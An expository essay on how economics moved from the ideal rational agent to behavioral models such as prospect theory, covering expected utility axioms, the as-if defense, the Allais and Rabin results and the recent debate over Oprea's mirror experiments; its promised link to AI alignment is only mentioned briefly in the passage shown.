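# How Economics, Cognitive Science and Game Theory Replaced the Ideal Rational Agent, and What It Suggests for AI Alignment

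## The ideal rational agent and the reasons for using it

The ideal rational agent is a model of a decision maker who always picks the best option. Economists, game theorists, psychologists and philosophers have built theories on it, some to predict what people do and others to work out what people ought to do. Its best-known version is homo economicus, the agent of standard economics. Hardly anyone who uses the model believes such a person exists. It is an idealization, a deliberately false simplification that makes a theory possible to solve or understand. Since the 1950s, researchers in several fields have replaced parts of it with more realistic but less tidy assumptions.

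AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Alignment researchers rely on two ideal agents: a rational human whose choices reveal what they want, and an advanced AI that maximizes expected utility.

### Five assumptions in one agent

The name homo economicus covers several largely unrelated assumptions, which Richard Thaler lists in *Behavioral Economics* (2016), his presidential address to the American Economic Association. The agent has well-defined preferences that do not contradict one another. Its beliefs are unbiased, meaning that they may be wrong but not consistently in the same direction. It finds the optimal choice however hard the problem, which takes unlimited computing power (Thaler's phrase is "as smart as the smartest economist"). It then carries out that choice, which takes unlimited willpower. It is also mainly selfish, with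 some room for kindness toward friends and family.

A person can have any of these traits without the rest. The theory of consistent choice doesn't require selfishness, for instance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a parent who would rather die than let a child die, a preference that fits expected utility theory. So when people in experiments are generous to strangers, their behavior is evidence against homo economicus but not against expected utility theory.

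### Consistent preferences and expected utility

Mathematicians have made the assumption of consistent preferences exact. The central quantity is expected utility: the sum of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an action $A$,

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent performs $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The rational agent picks the action with the highest total.

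It is not obvious why anyone should care about this particular sum. The standard answer comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 started from preferences and derived the formula. They considered preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and laid down four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
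- Transitivity: an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent who prefers B to A still does so when each comes as part of a gamble, with the same probability and the same alternative prize.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences obey all four axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value the agent's choices maximize. The agent need not know the function or calculate anything. An observer can work out the utilities from the preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with three holiday destinations. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The observer offers this person a lottery between Cardiff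 and Amsterdam and adjusts the odds until the lottery is exactly as attractive as Bangkok. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so nobody can conclude from these numbers alone that one person wants Cardiff more than another does.

Philosophers still argue about the axioms. Completeness seems reasonable for a choice between two investment funds, but much less so for a choice between teaching two people to read and enabling two people to live to sixty. For economists who define preference as whatever a person chooses, completeness holds automatically, because the person has to choose something. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgment, and a person may have no judgment about which option is better. Transitivity has a more practical defense. Someone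 who starts with A, and who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, will pay a little for each swap and end up with A again and less money. Coherence arguments about advanced AI start from much the same idea.

On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, Abram Demski summarizes the theorem as "best-average-case decision making". The average is over utilities, not money. Daniel Bernoulli illustrated the difference in 1738 with a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and pays either 20,000 ducats or nothing, at even odds. He held that a rich man could sensibly buy it but a poor man could not.

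Some numbers show why. Let utility be the square root of wealth. This is a concave function, one that rises ever more slowly, so that each further ducat adds less utility than the one before. Take a man whose whole fortune is 9,000 ducats:

$$U(\text{keep}) = \sqrt{9{,}000} \approx 94.9$$

$$EU(\text{buy}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{20{,}000} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0} \approx 70.7$$

He keeps his money, even though the ticket pays 1,000 ducats more on average than it costs. For him the gamble is worth only as much as 5,000 ducats in hand. Now take a man with a million ducats. Keeping his money gives him a utility of 1,000, and buying the ticket gives him

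$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1{,}011{,}000} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{991{,}000} \approx 1{,}000.5$$

so he buys. The two men face the same odds and have the same utility function, they choose differently, and neither has made a mistake.

### Why economists adopted the agent

Early economists had a more realistic view of people than the model of the ideal rational agent. Adam Smith wrote that people are overconfident and feel pain more sharply than pleasure. Irving Fisher, who produced the first modern theory of choice over time, doubted that it described anyone. He liked the story of the farmer who never mended his leaky roof, because he could not do it in the rain and did not need to when it was dry. John Maynard Keynes thought investors reacted absurdly to temporary changes in profits.

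According to Thaler, economists lost these intuitions when they made their field more mathematical after the Second World War. He conjectures, plausibly, that they adopted rational models because those were the easiest to solve. Once an economist has written down a goal and a set of constraints, finding the best choice is a calculus problem, whereas the observation that people muddle through provides no equation to solve.

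The model also made specific predictions. Economic theories usually predict only the direction of an effect, but the rational agent model predicts that many things should have no effect, such as the wording of a choice, the order of the options, or money that has been spent and can't be recovered. A prediction of no effect is easy to disprove if it is false, and much of the later work on anomalies (repeatable patterns of behavior that a theory rules out) depended on having a model this specific.

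The model also set a standard for good decisions. Someone deciding how to invest, or whether to take an umbrella, wants to know the best choice, not what most people do. Even the model's critics kept using it. According to the National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023), behavioral economists won wide acceptance partly because they took the utility-maximizing model as a baseline and added psychological elements to it.

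### The as-if defense

None of this answers the complaint that the assumptions are false. In the 1940s Richard Lester, an economist at Princeton, asked business owners how they decided on output and hiring. Their answers did not match the textbook account, in which a firm expands until the cost of one more unit equals the revenue from it. Fritz Machlup replied that owners could come close to the textbook result by intuition, without calculating it.

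Milton Friedman turned that reply into a general principle in 1953. He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. In his example, an observer can predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that the player rapidly calculates the angles from formulas. The player doesn't do this, but he would not be an expert if he could not somehow reach the same result. Friedman thought that competition makes firms behave as if they were maximizing their returns, because a business that strays far from doing so loses money and eventually closes. Under this as-if defense, a model with false assumptions is acceptable if people behave as if the assumptions were true.

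Both of Friedman's examples involve selection, since bad players do not become experts and bad firms do not last. Thaler's first reply is that economists apply the model to everybody. The standard theory of retirement saving, for example, is meant to cover the typical citizen, and no similar selection removes people who save too little.

His second reply is that some problems are too hard for people to solve optimally. A bright first grader can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a model of optimal play predicts that game well. If both players chose optimally in chess, every game would end the same way. But some games between grandmasters end in a win for White, some in a win for Black and some in a draw, so even the best human players do not optimize. Economists nonetheless assume that people are as good at working out how much to save for retirement as they are at deciding how many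 eggs to buy.

The chess example proves only that grandmasters make mistakes, which Friedman could have granted. He asked for predictions good enough for the purpose at hand, and small errors that cancel out across many people would do the model little harm. Errors that all lean the same way are a bigger problem because averaging doesn't remove them. For example, most Americans believe that gun homicides outnumber gun suicides, when gun suicides are nearly twice as common. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky traced errors of this sort to people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

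Practice might bring people's choices closer to the ideal agent's, as it makes billiard players good at their shots. But Thaler points out that people mostly get practice where little is at stake. A household buys milk twice a week and chooses a career or a pension plan a handful of times. Even with practice, people can fail to learn. Thaler and Kahneman once had business students circle five numbers, divided as they liked between a "heads" row and a "tails" row. A coin flip and a numbered chip then picked the winning number, which paid $2 in the heads row and $3 in the tails row. Circling only tails is plainly best, and about half the students did so, while the others mixed the two. Over nine more rounds, with winners paid in cash on the spot, one student switched to all tails and another switched away from it. This was a single small experiment that Thaler and Kahneman never published,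 but the task was far easier than planning for retirement.

The as-if defense holds up well for practiced people on manageable problems with quick feedback, and for settings where failure drives people out. This is a narrower range than Friedman wanted. Elsewhere, economists have to check whether the rational model predicts what people do. Thaler agrees with Friedman that economists should judge theories by their predictions, but he thinks the rational model often fails that test.

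### One theory, two jobs

Thaler argues that economists used one theory both to find the best choice and to describe what people actually choose. That could work if everyone were perfectly rational, but he compares doing it in the actual world to using a hammer both to drive nails and to paint. He would keep expected utility theory as the standard for decisions under risk and add descriptive theories alongside it, beginning with prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979.

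Much of the dispute over rationality looks different once we separate describing how people choose from advising them how to choose. If people violate the independence axiom, expected utility theory has failed as a description, but whether they ought to obey the axiom remains an open question, just as a student's wrong sum is no evidence against arithmetic. It is also a mistake to assume that, just because a rule gives good advice, people follow it. The economist Kenneth Arrow noticed in 1986 how often his colleagues did this. A theorist works for months to solve a difficult economic problem, then assumes that the people in the model have already solved it. Rational expectations, the assumption that agents' forecasts match the model's own predictions, builds this mistake into macroeconomics.

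### Air and gravity

Thaler has no objection to economists starting with an idealized model, just as physics students start with objects falling in a vacuum. But physicists went on to account for air resistance, while economists, he complains, spent years denying that air existed or insisting that it did not matter.

That comparison treats the rational agent as a first step. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), which defines idealization as the intentional introduction of distortion into theories, helps to show why this is only one way to read it. In a later review, Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, call the kinds Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models, and hold that each needs its own justification. A Galilean idealization makes a problem tractable for now, and the modeler means to relax it later. A minimalist idealization is there to stay, because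 it strips away everything except the few causes that matter most. (In the multiple-models kind, scientists keep several incompatible models of one thing and use each for what it does well.)

John Stuart Mill's economic man was closer to the minimalist kind. Mill wrote in 1836 that political economy considers a person only as someone who wants wealth, can judge how to get it, dislikes work and wants luxuries now. He knew that people have other motives, but he thought the ones he included were the strong and steady ones in economic life. The philosopher Uskali Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, restates this as a claim that the other motives have a negligible effect, which can be true even though the picture of the person is false. Mäki also describes using the ideal agent as a benchmark, which explains nothing by itself. The researcher measures how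 far real behavior departs from the benchmark, then looks for the causes among the things the model left out.

Mäki has a good objection to the vacuum analogy, which Friedman also used. Assuming a vacuum means setting a disturbance, air resistance, to zero. The economic counterpart is setting all motives other than profit to zero. Maximization is the force under study, so its counterpart in physics is gravity, not air resistance. The success of the vacuum assumption therefore does not support the assumption that people maximize.

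Philosophers also disagree about whether modelers can ever remove their idealizations. Weisberg held that the ultimate goal of Galilean idealization is a complete representation, and critics reply that no science has one. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, think this standard is too demanding and that scientists can check a model by relaxing one assumption at a time. For example, in 1913 Niels Bohr described the electron in a hydrogen atom with Newton's mechanics, ignoring relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity. His version predicted fine details of hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's had missed, and it matched Bohr's results for slow electrons. This check was useful even though Sommerfeld still treated the proton as if it had no inner structure.

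Economists have done something similar with self-control. One popular model adds a single number, beta, to represent how much extra weight a person puts on the present. When beta equals one, there is no extra weight and the model reduces to the standard agent. This adjustment keeps the assumption that people maximize, and giving up that assumption would be a more fundamental change.

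## Choice under risk: from expected utility to prospect theory

Expected utility theory ran into trouble early. In 1953, nine years after von Neumann and Morgenstern published their axioms, the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that many people answer in a way no utility function can produce. In the usual modern version, people first choose between

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing

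and then between

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people pick A and then D. To see what is wrong with this, put the arbitrary zero of the utility scale at getting nothing. With prizes in millions, an expected utility maximizer who picks A must have

$$U(1) > 0.10\,U(5) + 0.89\,U(1), \quad \text{so} \quad 0.11\,U(1) > 0.10\,U(5)$$

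and one who picks D must have

$$0.10\,U(5) > 0.11\,U(1)$$

These contradict each other, however much or little the person dislikes risk.

The choices violate the independence axiom. A and B both contain an 89% chance of $1 million. Allais replaced that chance in both with an 89% chance of winning nothing, which gives C and D, so under the axiom the ranking should not change. People who switch evidently treat the step from 99% to certainty as larger than the step from 10% to 11%.

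Professionals make these inconsistent choices too. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked 156 money managers to choose between a certain $25,000 and a bet on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The bet paid $75,000 for a change above 35 points, nothing for a change between 30 and 35, and $25,000 for a change below 30. Most (68%) took the certain money. When both options were altered to pay nothing for a change below 30, 77% preferred the $75,000 bet. Over half of the managers made the inconsistent pair of choices. Their bets were hypothetical, but 46% of a group of Stanford students did the same with small bets on a football game, where one student in ten received real winnings.

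### Throwing away ten dollars

Allais thought his subjects' choices were reasonable, and some philosophers agree. The choices people made in a problem from Kahneman and Tversky, which Thaler retells, are harder to defend. Subjects faced two decisions together. In the first, they chose between a sure $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and 84% took the sure $240. In the second, they chose between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% gambled.

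Each choice looks sensible alone. But the subjects were choosing a pair, and the pairs add up like this:

| | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $240, and gamble on the loss | win $240 | lose $760 |
| Gamble on the $1,000, and sure loss of $750 | win $250 | lose $750 |

The popular pair is $10 worse in both columns. Economists call such an option dominated because another option has the same odds and pays more. When Kahneman and Tversky showed a different group the two pairs already added up, every subject chose the better one. So people end up with the dominated pair because they make the two decisions separately, playing safe with gains and gambling with losses.

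### Small bets and large ones

In expected utility theory, dislike of risk comes entirely from the curve of the utility function, as it did for the poor man with Bernoulli's lottery ticket. Over a range of $100 or so, the curve should be nearly straight for anyone with an ordinary lifetime income. Yet many people turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin worked out how curved a utility function has to be to produce that refusal.

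A rough version of his argument takes only a few lines. Suppose someone would turn down this bet at any level of wealth. Then the $110 gain adds no more utility than the $100 loss takes away, so a dollar in the range just above the person's wealth is worth, on average, at most 10/11 of a dollar in the range just below it. Since the curve never gets steeper, the value of an extra dollar must fall to 10/11 or less with every $210 of added wealth:

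$$U'(x + 210) \le \tfrac{10}{11}\,U'(x)$$

That is a very fast decline. Count the value of one dollar at current wealth as one unit. Then all the money in the world adds at most

$$210\left(1 + \tfrac{10}{11} + \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \dots\right) = 2{,}310 \text{ units}$$

Going down, each dollar becomes more valuable at the same rate or faster. A loss of $1,680, which is eight steps of $210, therefore costs at least

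$$210\left(1 + 1.1 + 1.1^2 + \dots + 1.1^7\right) \approx 2{,}400 \text{ units}$$

So this person would refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning any sum, however large. Rabin's tighter bounds lower that loss to $1,000. Hardly anyone would refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning a billion, so the curvature of utility over wealth can't be why people refuse the small bet. An economist can avoid the result by defining utility over the outcome of each bet instead of over total wealth. But that gives up part of the standard theory, and Kahneman and Tversky had already made that change in 1979.

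### Four defenses of the old theory

Economists had several stock replies to such findings. Thaler says they made these replies mostly in workshops rather than in print. He is a partisan in this dispute, but he has evidence on each reply.

Large majorities of subjects, 84% and 87%, chose the two options that together form the dominated pair. Random mistakes would not produce this pattern, which counts against the mildest reply, that people's mistakes are random and cancel out.

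Many economists also suspected that people answer carelessly when nothing is at stake. The best-known test concerns preference reversals, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered in 1971. They offered people two bets, for example a 35/36 chance of winning $10 and an 11/36 chance of winning $30. Subjects chose the bet they preferred and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Most of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to find the psychologists' mistake, which they suspected was the use of hypothetical payoffs, although Lichtenstein and Slovic had already repeated the result with real money in a Las Vegas casino. When Grether and Plott paid real money, subjects were more attentive and their answers became less noisy, but reversals became more frequent.

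Larger sums don't seem to help much either. Tversky and Kahneman describe experiments from 1991 in which students at Beijing University could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at these stakes, the students valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value. They showed little of the usual caution about likely prizes, but this was true at low stakes as well. Tversky and Kahneman attribute it to the method, because the students named selling prices, and people tend to name higher prices than their choices imply.

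Thaler's point that people get little practice at high-stakes decisions largely answers the objection that they learn. He also explains why the business students in his coin experiment failed to improve. They got immediate feedback, but it rewarded the wrong strategy. Whenever the coin came up heads, students who had circled some heads numbers were pleased to still be in the game, and occasionally one of them won. Professional experience doesn't seem to solve the problem either, judging by the money managers.

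The last defense was that markets correct people's errors. Thaler asks how they would do so. A firm whose customers make a mistake can teach them better or profit from the mistake, and profiting from it usually makes more money. In one study of three gyms, customers could pay $70 a month for unlimited visits or $100 for ten tickets. Those on the monthly plan went so seldom that they paid over $17 a visit on average, when tickets would have cost them $10. They may have bought the membership to make themselves exercise, but if so, it worked badly. Either way, a rival gym would gain nothing by telling them they were overpaying. The defense is stronger for financial markets, where traders can bet against other people's mistakes, though even there prices can be far from value.

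### Prospect theory's two functions

All this evidence counted against expected utility theory without providing anything to use in its place. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory did. It has a value function for outcomes and a weighting function for probabilities. In the 1992 version, the value of a gain or loss of $x$ dollars is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

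Here $x$ is a change from a reference point, usually what the person has now. Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers separately for 25 graduate students, and the medians were 0.88 for both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and 2.25 for $\lambda$. Exponents below one mean that people become less sensitive to changes further from the reference point, so going from $10 to $20 feels like a bigger gain than going from $110 to $120. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. The median student wanted a prize of $202 to make up for an even chance of losing $100. Someone with these preferences turns down Rabin's small bet but can still accept some large ones, because a prize of two or three times the loss is enough at any size.

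The weight on a probability $p$ of a gain is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

with a median $\gamma$ of 0.61. Losses have the same formula with an exponent of 0.69. This function gives a 1% chance a weight of about 5.5% and a 99% chance a weight of about 91%. The step from 99% to certainty counts about ten times as much as the step from 10% to 11%.

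Together, the two functions produce what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. People avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a gain is unlikely, which is why they buy lottery tickets. With losses they do the opposite, gambling to avoid a likely loss and paying to be rid of an unlikely one, which is why they buy insurance. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of the pattern.

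### A flaw and its repair

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky turned each outcome's probability into a weight separately, and this could make a dominated gamble look better. Compare a 10% chance of $100 with a gamble that offers a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99. The split gamble is plainly worse. But small probabilities get extra weight, so two 5% chances together weigh more than one 10% chance. Using the 1992 functions for illustration, where $w(0.05)$ is 0.1316 and $w(0.10)$ is 0.1863:

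$$\text{10\% chance of \$100:} \quad 0.1863 \times 57.54 \approx 10.72$$

$$\text{split gamble:} \quad 0.1316 \times 57.54 + 0.1316 \times 57.04 \approx 15.08$$

Kahneman and Tversky had assumed that people spot obviously dominated options and discard them before weighing anything up. Some critics disliked this extra step. The 1992 version avoids it with an idea that John Quiggin had published in 1982. The modeler ranks the gains from worst to best, and the weight on outcome $i$ is the difference between two cumulative weights, one for doing at least that well and one for doing better:

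$$\pi_i = w(p_i + \dots + p_n) - w(p_{i+1} + \dots + p_n)$$

Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst. In the example, the $100 prize keeps its weight of 0.1316, but the $99 prize gets only 0.1863 minus 0.1316, or 0.0547. The split gamble is now worth 10.69, just below 10.72, as it should be.

People do choose dominated gambles when the wording hides the dominance. Tversky and Kahneman concede that their new version, which rules out these choices, can no longer explain them.

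### Checking the fitted numbers

We can use the median parameters to predict the choice between $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000. The gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as attractive:

$$w(0.25) \approx 0.291, \qquad 1{,}000 \times 0.291^{1/0.88} \approx \$246$$

So the formula slightly favors the gamble, valuing it at $6 more than the sure $240, but 84% of subjects took the sure money. The same parameters predict the other half of the problem much better. They make a 75% chance of losing $1,000 about as bad as a certain loss of $588, which is far better than the alternative of losing $750 for certain, and 87% of subjects did gamble.

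The prediction missed partly because the parameters come from other people and from prizes of no more than $400. The median student in 1992 valued a 25% chance of $100 at $25, its expected value, so this group showed no caution at those odds. Their valuations of gains also rose a little more slowly than the prizes, whereas the power function makes the two rise in proportion. Extending the formula to $1,000 therefore probably overvalues the gamble.

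The parameters don't always reproduce the results of the experiment they were estimated from. They imply that it takes a prize of about $274 to offset an even chance of losing $100, but the median student accepted $202. (Each parameter is a separate median, so together they need not describe any actual person.) The parameters also fail to predict the choice of A and D in Allais's problem. The weighting function allows that choice if people value $5 million between about 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as $1 million. Under expected utility theory, this ratio would have to be both above and below 1.1. But an exponent of 0.88 makes the ratio 4.1, so the fitted formula predicts B and D.

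The general shapes of the functions are thus much better supported than the specific numbers. Tversky and Kahneman said they focused on the qualitative pattern because testing fitted parameters also tests the chosen formula. An economist who applies the paper's values of 0.88 and 2.25 to pensions or house purchases is relying on figures that summarize the choices of 25 students.

### Why economists took it up

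The 1979 paper became the most cited in the history of economics, according to Uri Simonsohn, a behavioral scientist who writes for the research-methods blog Data Colada. Prospect theory probably had more success than other critiques of rational choice partly because it came as equations, which economists could put into their existing models. The agent still maximizes, so an economist can solve for the best option as before, using gains, losses and decision weights in place of wealth and probabilities.

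The formula also contains expected utility as a special case, in which $\gamma$ is one, so that the weights equal the probabilities, and $x$ stands for total wealth. (Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 then gives the square root function that explained Bernoulli's two men.) Researchers could therefore estimate how far $\gamma$ was from one without first rejecting expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman knew that colleagues feared chaos if they gave up rationality, and replied that "human choices are orderly, although not always rational."

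Prospect theory is incomplete. Before anyone can apply its equations, someone has to decide what counts as a gain, what counts as a loss and which decisions people consider together. Tversky and Kahneman said that no formal theory of this step existed. The paired problem depends on this step, because subjects who added up the two decisions would have seen the $10 difference.

### Taste or mistake

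Prospect theory describes choices but leaves open why people make them. Someone who pays $5 for a 10% chance of $25 may enjoy long shots, or may find the gamble hard to value and make a rough guess. An adviser should respect the choice if the person enjoys long shots, but correct the estimate if it was a bad guess.

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea tried to tell the two apart. He showed subjects sets of 100 boxes, for instance 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, a subject received the contents of one box opened at random. In the version he calls a mirror, the subject received the average of all 100 boxes, here $22.50 for certain. Subjects chose between each set and increasing sums of money, which showed how much they valued it. A mirror involves no risk, so attitudes to risk cannot affect its value,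 and any valuation other than the average is an error.

The 184 subjects in the main experiment priced mirrors much as they priced lotteries. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong, even though nobody in the relevant range could lose money. The people who showed the pattern most in lotteries also tended to show it most in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. 82% showed it in mirrors, and only 14% showed it in lotteries alone. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk is error that arises because lotteries are hard to value. In a further test, changing how he asked for prices moved the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did.

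In 2025 Daniel Banki, Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalyzed his data and attributed his results to subjects' confusion. Before starting, each subject had answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery and four about a mirror, retrying after each wrong answer. Simonsohn reports on Data Colada that 75% got at least one wrong. Among the other 25%, the median subject priced mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Subjects also showed confusion in their pricing. Of all subjects, 21% gave an incoherent answer, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of it, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

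Simonsohn also explains how confusion could produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. If people answer at random on a scale from $0 to $25, their average answer will be near the middle. That is too high for a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and too low for a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50. Near either end of a scale, there is more room to err in one direction, so random errors shift the average that way instead of canceling out. This is a problem for the old defense of expected utility theory, and also for anyone who takes such prices as evidence of people's tastes.

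A choice between two options avoids the problem, because random answers push the result toward an even split. Wu used such choices and found large differences between lotteries and mirrors. But Oprea cites a 2023 study by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices in both.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects to the use of the median. Among subjects who made no mistakes on the questions, the average mirror price still departs from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remains. He adds that the questions were meant to train subjects, and that errors fell sharply as they went through them. The reply shows that the effect persists among careful subjects, but the average can't show how widespread it is, because a minority of bad answers pulled toward the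 middle would move the average without moving the median.

In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea argues that such answers should be kept because they are what he designed the mirrors to measure. He says that subtracting the mirror errors from the lottery prices leaves very little of the prospect theory pattern. Both sides accept that bad guesses can produce the pattern, but they disagree about how much of it bad guesses produced in earlier experiments. The figures of 21% and 3% suggest that Oprea's subjects were unusually confused, so his results may exaggerate the problem in older work.

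Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that the pattern can occur without risk and takes this as support for prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that the pattern must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", and they based the value function partly on how people perceive brightness and temperature, where no risk is involved. Part of the dispute is about the word "preference". Wakker complains that Oprea uses it only for choices that reflect a person's real interests, whereas most economists use it for whatever people choose. Readers who missed the footnote explaining this thought Oprea had refuted prospect theory. Oprea says he did not mean to. He sees his experiment as support for a long-standing reading of the theory, that it describes the shortcuts people take when a gamble is hard to value.

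The largest study so far favors the critics on the facts. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ran experiments with more than 4,000 people, using a different design. Subjects chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30, or between two certain payments, at least one of them written as an arithmetic problem. The researchers studied caution over small stakes and the common ratio effect, a relative of the Allais paradox in which people become more willing to take the riskier option when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. Subjects also filled in a table of each option's odds and payments, to check whether they had understood it.

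When the risk was real, subjects chose the safe option 74% of the time, whereas someone who cared only about the average payoff would have chosen it half the time. Subjects who filled in the table correctly were, if anything, more cautious than those who got it wrong. Some people mistook the risk-free tasks for gambles. When Bernheim and colleagues excluded those cases, or made the absence of risk more obvious, caution and the common ratio effect became much weaker in the risk-free tasks but remained strong in the risky ones.

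This is good evidence that simple confusion does not explain people's caution about real gambles, but weaker evidence that the caution serves them well, because people can understand their options and still choose badly. In the risk-free tasks, where the larger payment was always the right answer, a substantial share of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in the table correctly.

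## How much economics and public policy changed

Publication counts suggest that behavioral economics, which grew out of this work on risk and judgment, changed economics less than people imply when they credit it with ending homo economicus. *One Sentence at a Time* (Delcey, Goutsmedt and Truc, 2025) found that by the late 2010s just over 1% of economics articles cited Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. *The Rise of Behavioural Economics* (Geiger, 2015) searched the full text of economics journals and found the field's name in almost 2% of articles from 2010. In the five most influential journals, about 4% of articles used it during the 2000s. These measures are rough, since an author can name the field only to criticize it, or use its ideas without naming it.

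Behavioral economists did take over much of the research on rationality. Delcey and colleagues used a language model to search nearly 290,000 English-language economics articles published between 1900 and 2009 and select the tenth whose wording was closest to how economists of each period wrote about rationality. They then grouped the selected articles from 1960 onward by shared references. By the 2000s, behavioral groups made up about 30% of the selected articles, roughly the share that work on rational expectations had held in the 1980s. But because the selection covered a tenth of economics articles, that 30% was only about 3% of the total.

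Much of the rest of economics moved away from theory of any kind. Thaler cites figures showing that the share of theory papers in the leading journals fell from 50.7% in 1963 to 19.1% in 2011. An economist who measures how a new tax affected cigarette sales may not need much of a theory about whether smokers are rational or how they make decisions.

### A return to Adam Smith, or a tamed revolution

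Thaler sees the change in economics as a return to Adam Smith's open-minded approach, with better data and statistics, rather than a revolution. He predicts that the term "behavioral economics" will eventually disappear because all economics will be as behavioral as its topic requires. This is hard to check by counting uses of the term, since it would also disappear if economists lost interest.

Antara Haldar argued in Project Syndicate in 2023 that behavioral ideas should have revolutionized economics. In her account, economists instead accepted exceptions at the edges of the field, which eased the pressure to change its core assumptions. She writes that behavioral ideas entered the textbooks on individual choice but had little effect elsewhere, and that macroeconomists largely ignored them.

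Haldar and Thaler mostly agree about what happened. The rational model's survival doesn't trouble Thaler, because he wants to keep it as the theory of good decisions. Citation data lend some support to Haldar's reading. Truc (2022) found that individual behavioral papers have drawn less on psychology since the 1980s, although there are now so many of them that psychology's overall presence in economics has grown.

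### Why Simon's program stayed small

Herbert Simon had proposed a much bigger change. In 1955 he rejected maximization, arguing that people with limited information and computing power look for an option that is good enough. He won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978. Yet the share of economics articles citing his 1955 paper never rose above about 0.2%, and Delcey and colleagues found only small, short-lived groups of researchers building on his work. Economists adopted his phrase "bounded rationality", but Geiger concludes that they did not adopt the concept. Behavioral economists mostly use the phrase for departures from the standard model, which Simon wanted to replace.

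Svorenčík and Truc's *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications* brings together several explanations from historians. One is that Simon gave economists little they could calculate with. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought that the lack of a formal approach held the subject back for years. Most economists who cited Simon cited the 1955 paper, which came closest to the mathematics they were used to.

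Timing and strategy may have mattered as well. Simon attacked the rational model when economists were growing more confident in it, whereas Kahneman and Tversky arrived when several of its main applications were in trouble. Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler also published in the leading general journals, while many of those who continued the older traditions wrote for specialized ones. Simon turned increasingly to psychology and artificial intelligence and did not build a lasting group of economists.

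Money also helped the newer approach. In 1984 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began funding behavioral economics, intending to support both Simon's approach and Kahneman and Tversky's. Within a year or so Kahneman and Tversky's had become dominant, and Simon abandoned the program. From 1994, two-week summer schools trained doctoral students in a subject most universities did not yet teach, as the National Academies' *Development of Behavioral Economics* (2023) recounts.

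But the funding can't explain how the newer program got started. By 1980 Kahneman and Tversky's paper was already being cited more often each year than Simon's, and Delcey and colleagues find a research group forming around it in articles from 1977 to 1984. Simon's lack of usable equations fits this timing better, because prospect theory had equations from the start. Still, historians have only one success and one failure to compare, and the two differed in many ways, so historians can't say how much each difference contributed.

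### Portable extensions

In 2013 Rabin recommended the successful approach to other economists, urging them to write "portable extensions of existing models". Such an extension adds one or two parameters to a standard model, and setting them to particular values gives back the original model. It is portable if economists can apply it wherever they already use the standard model, without inventing a new explanation for each setting.

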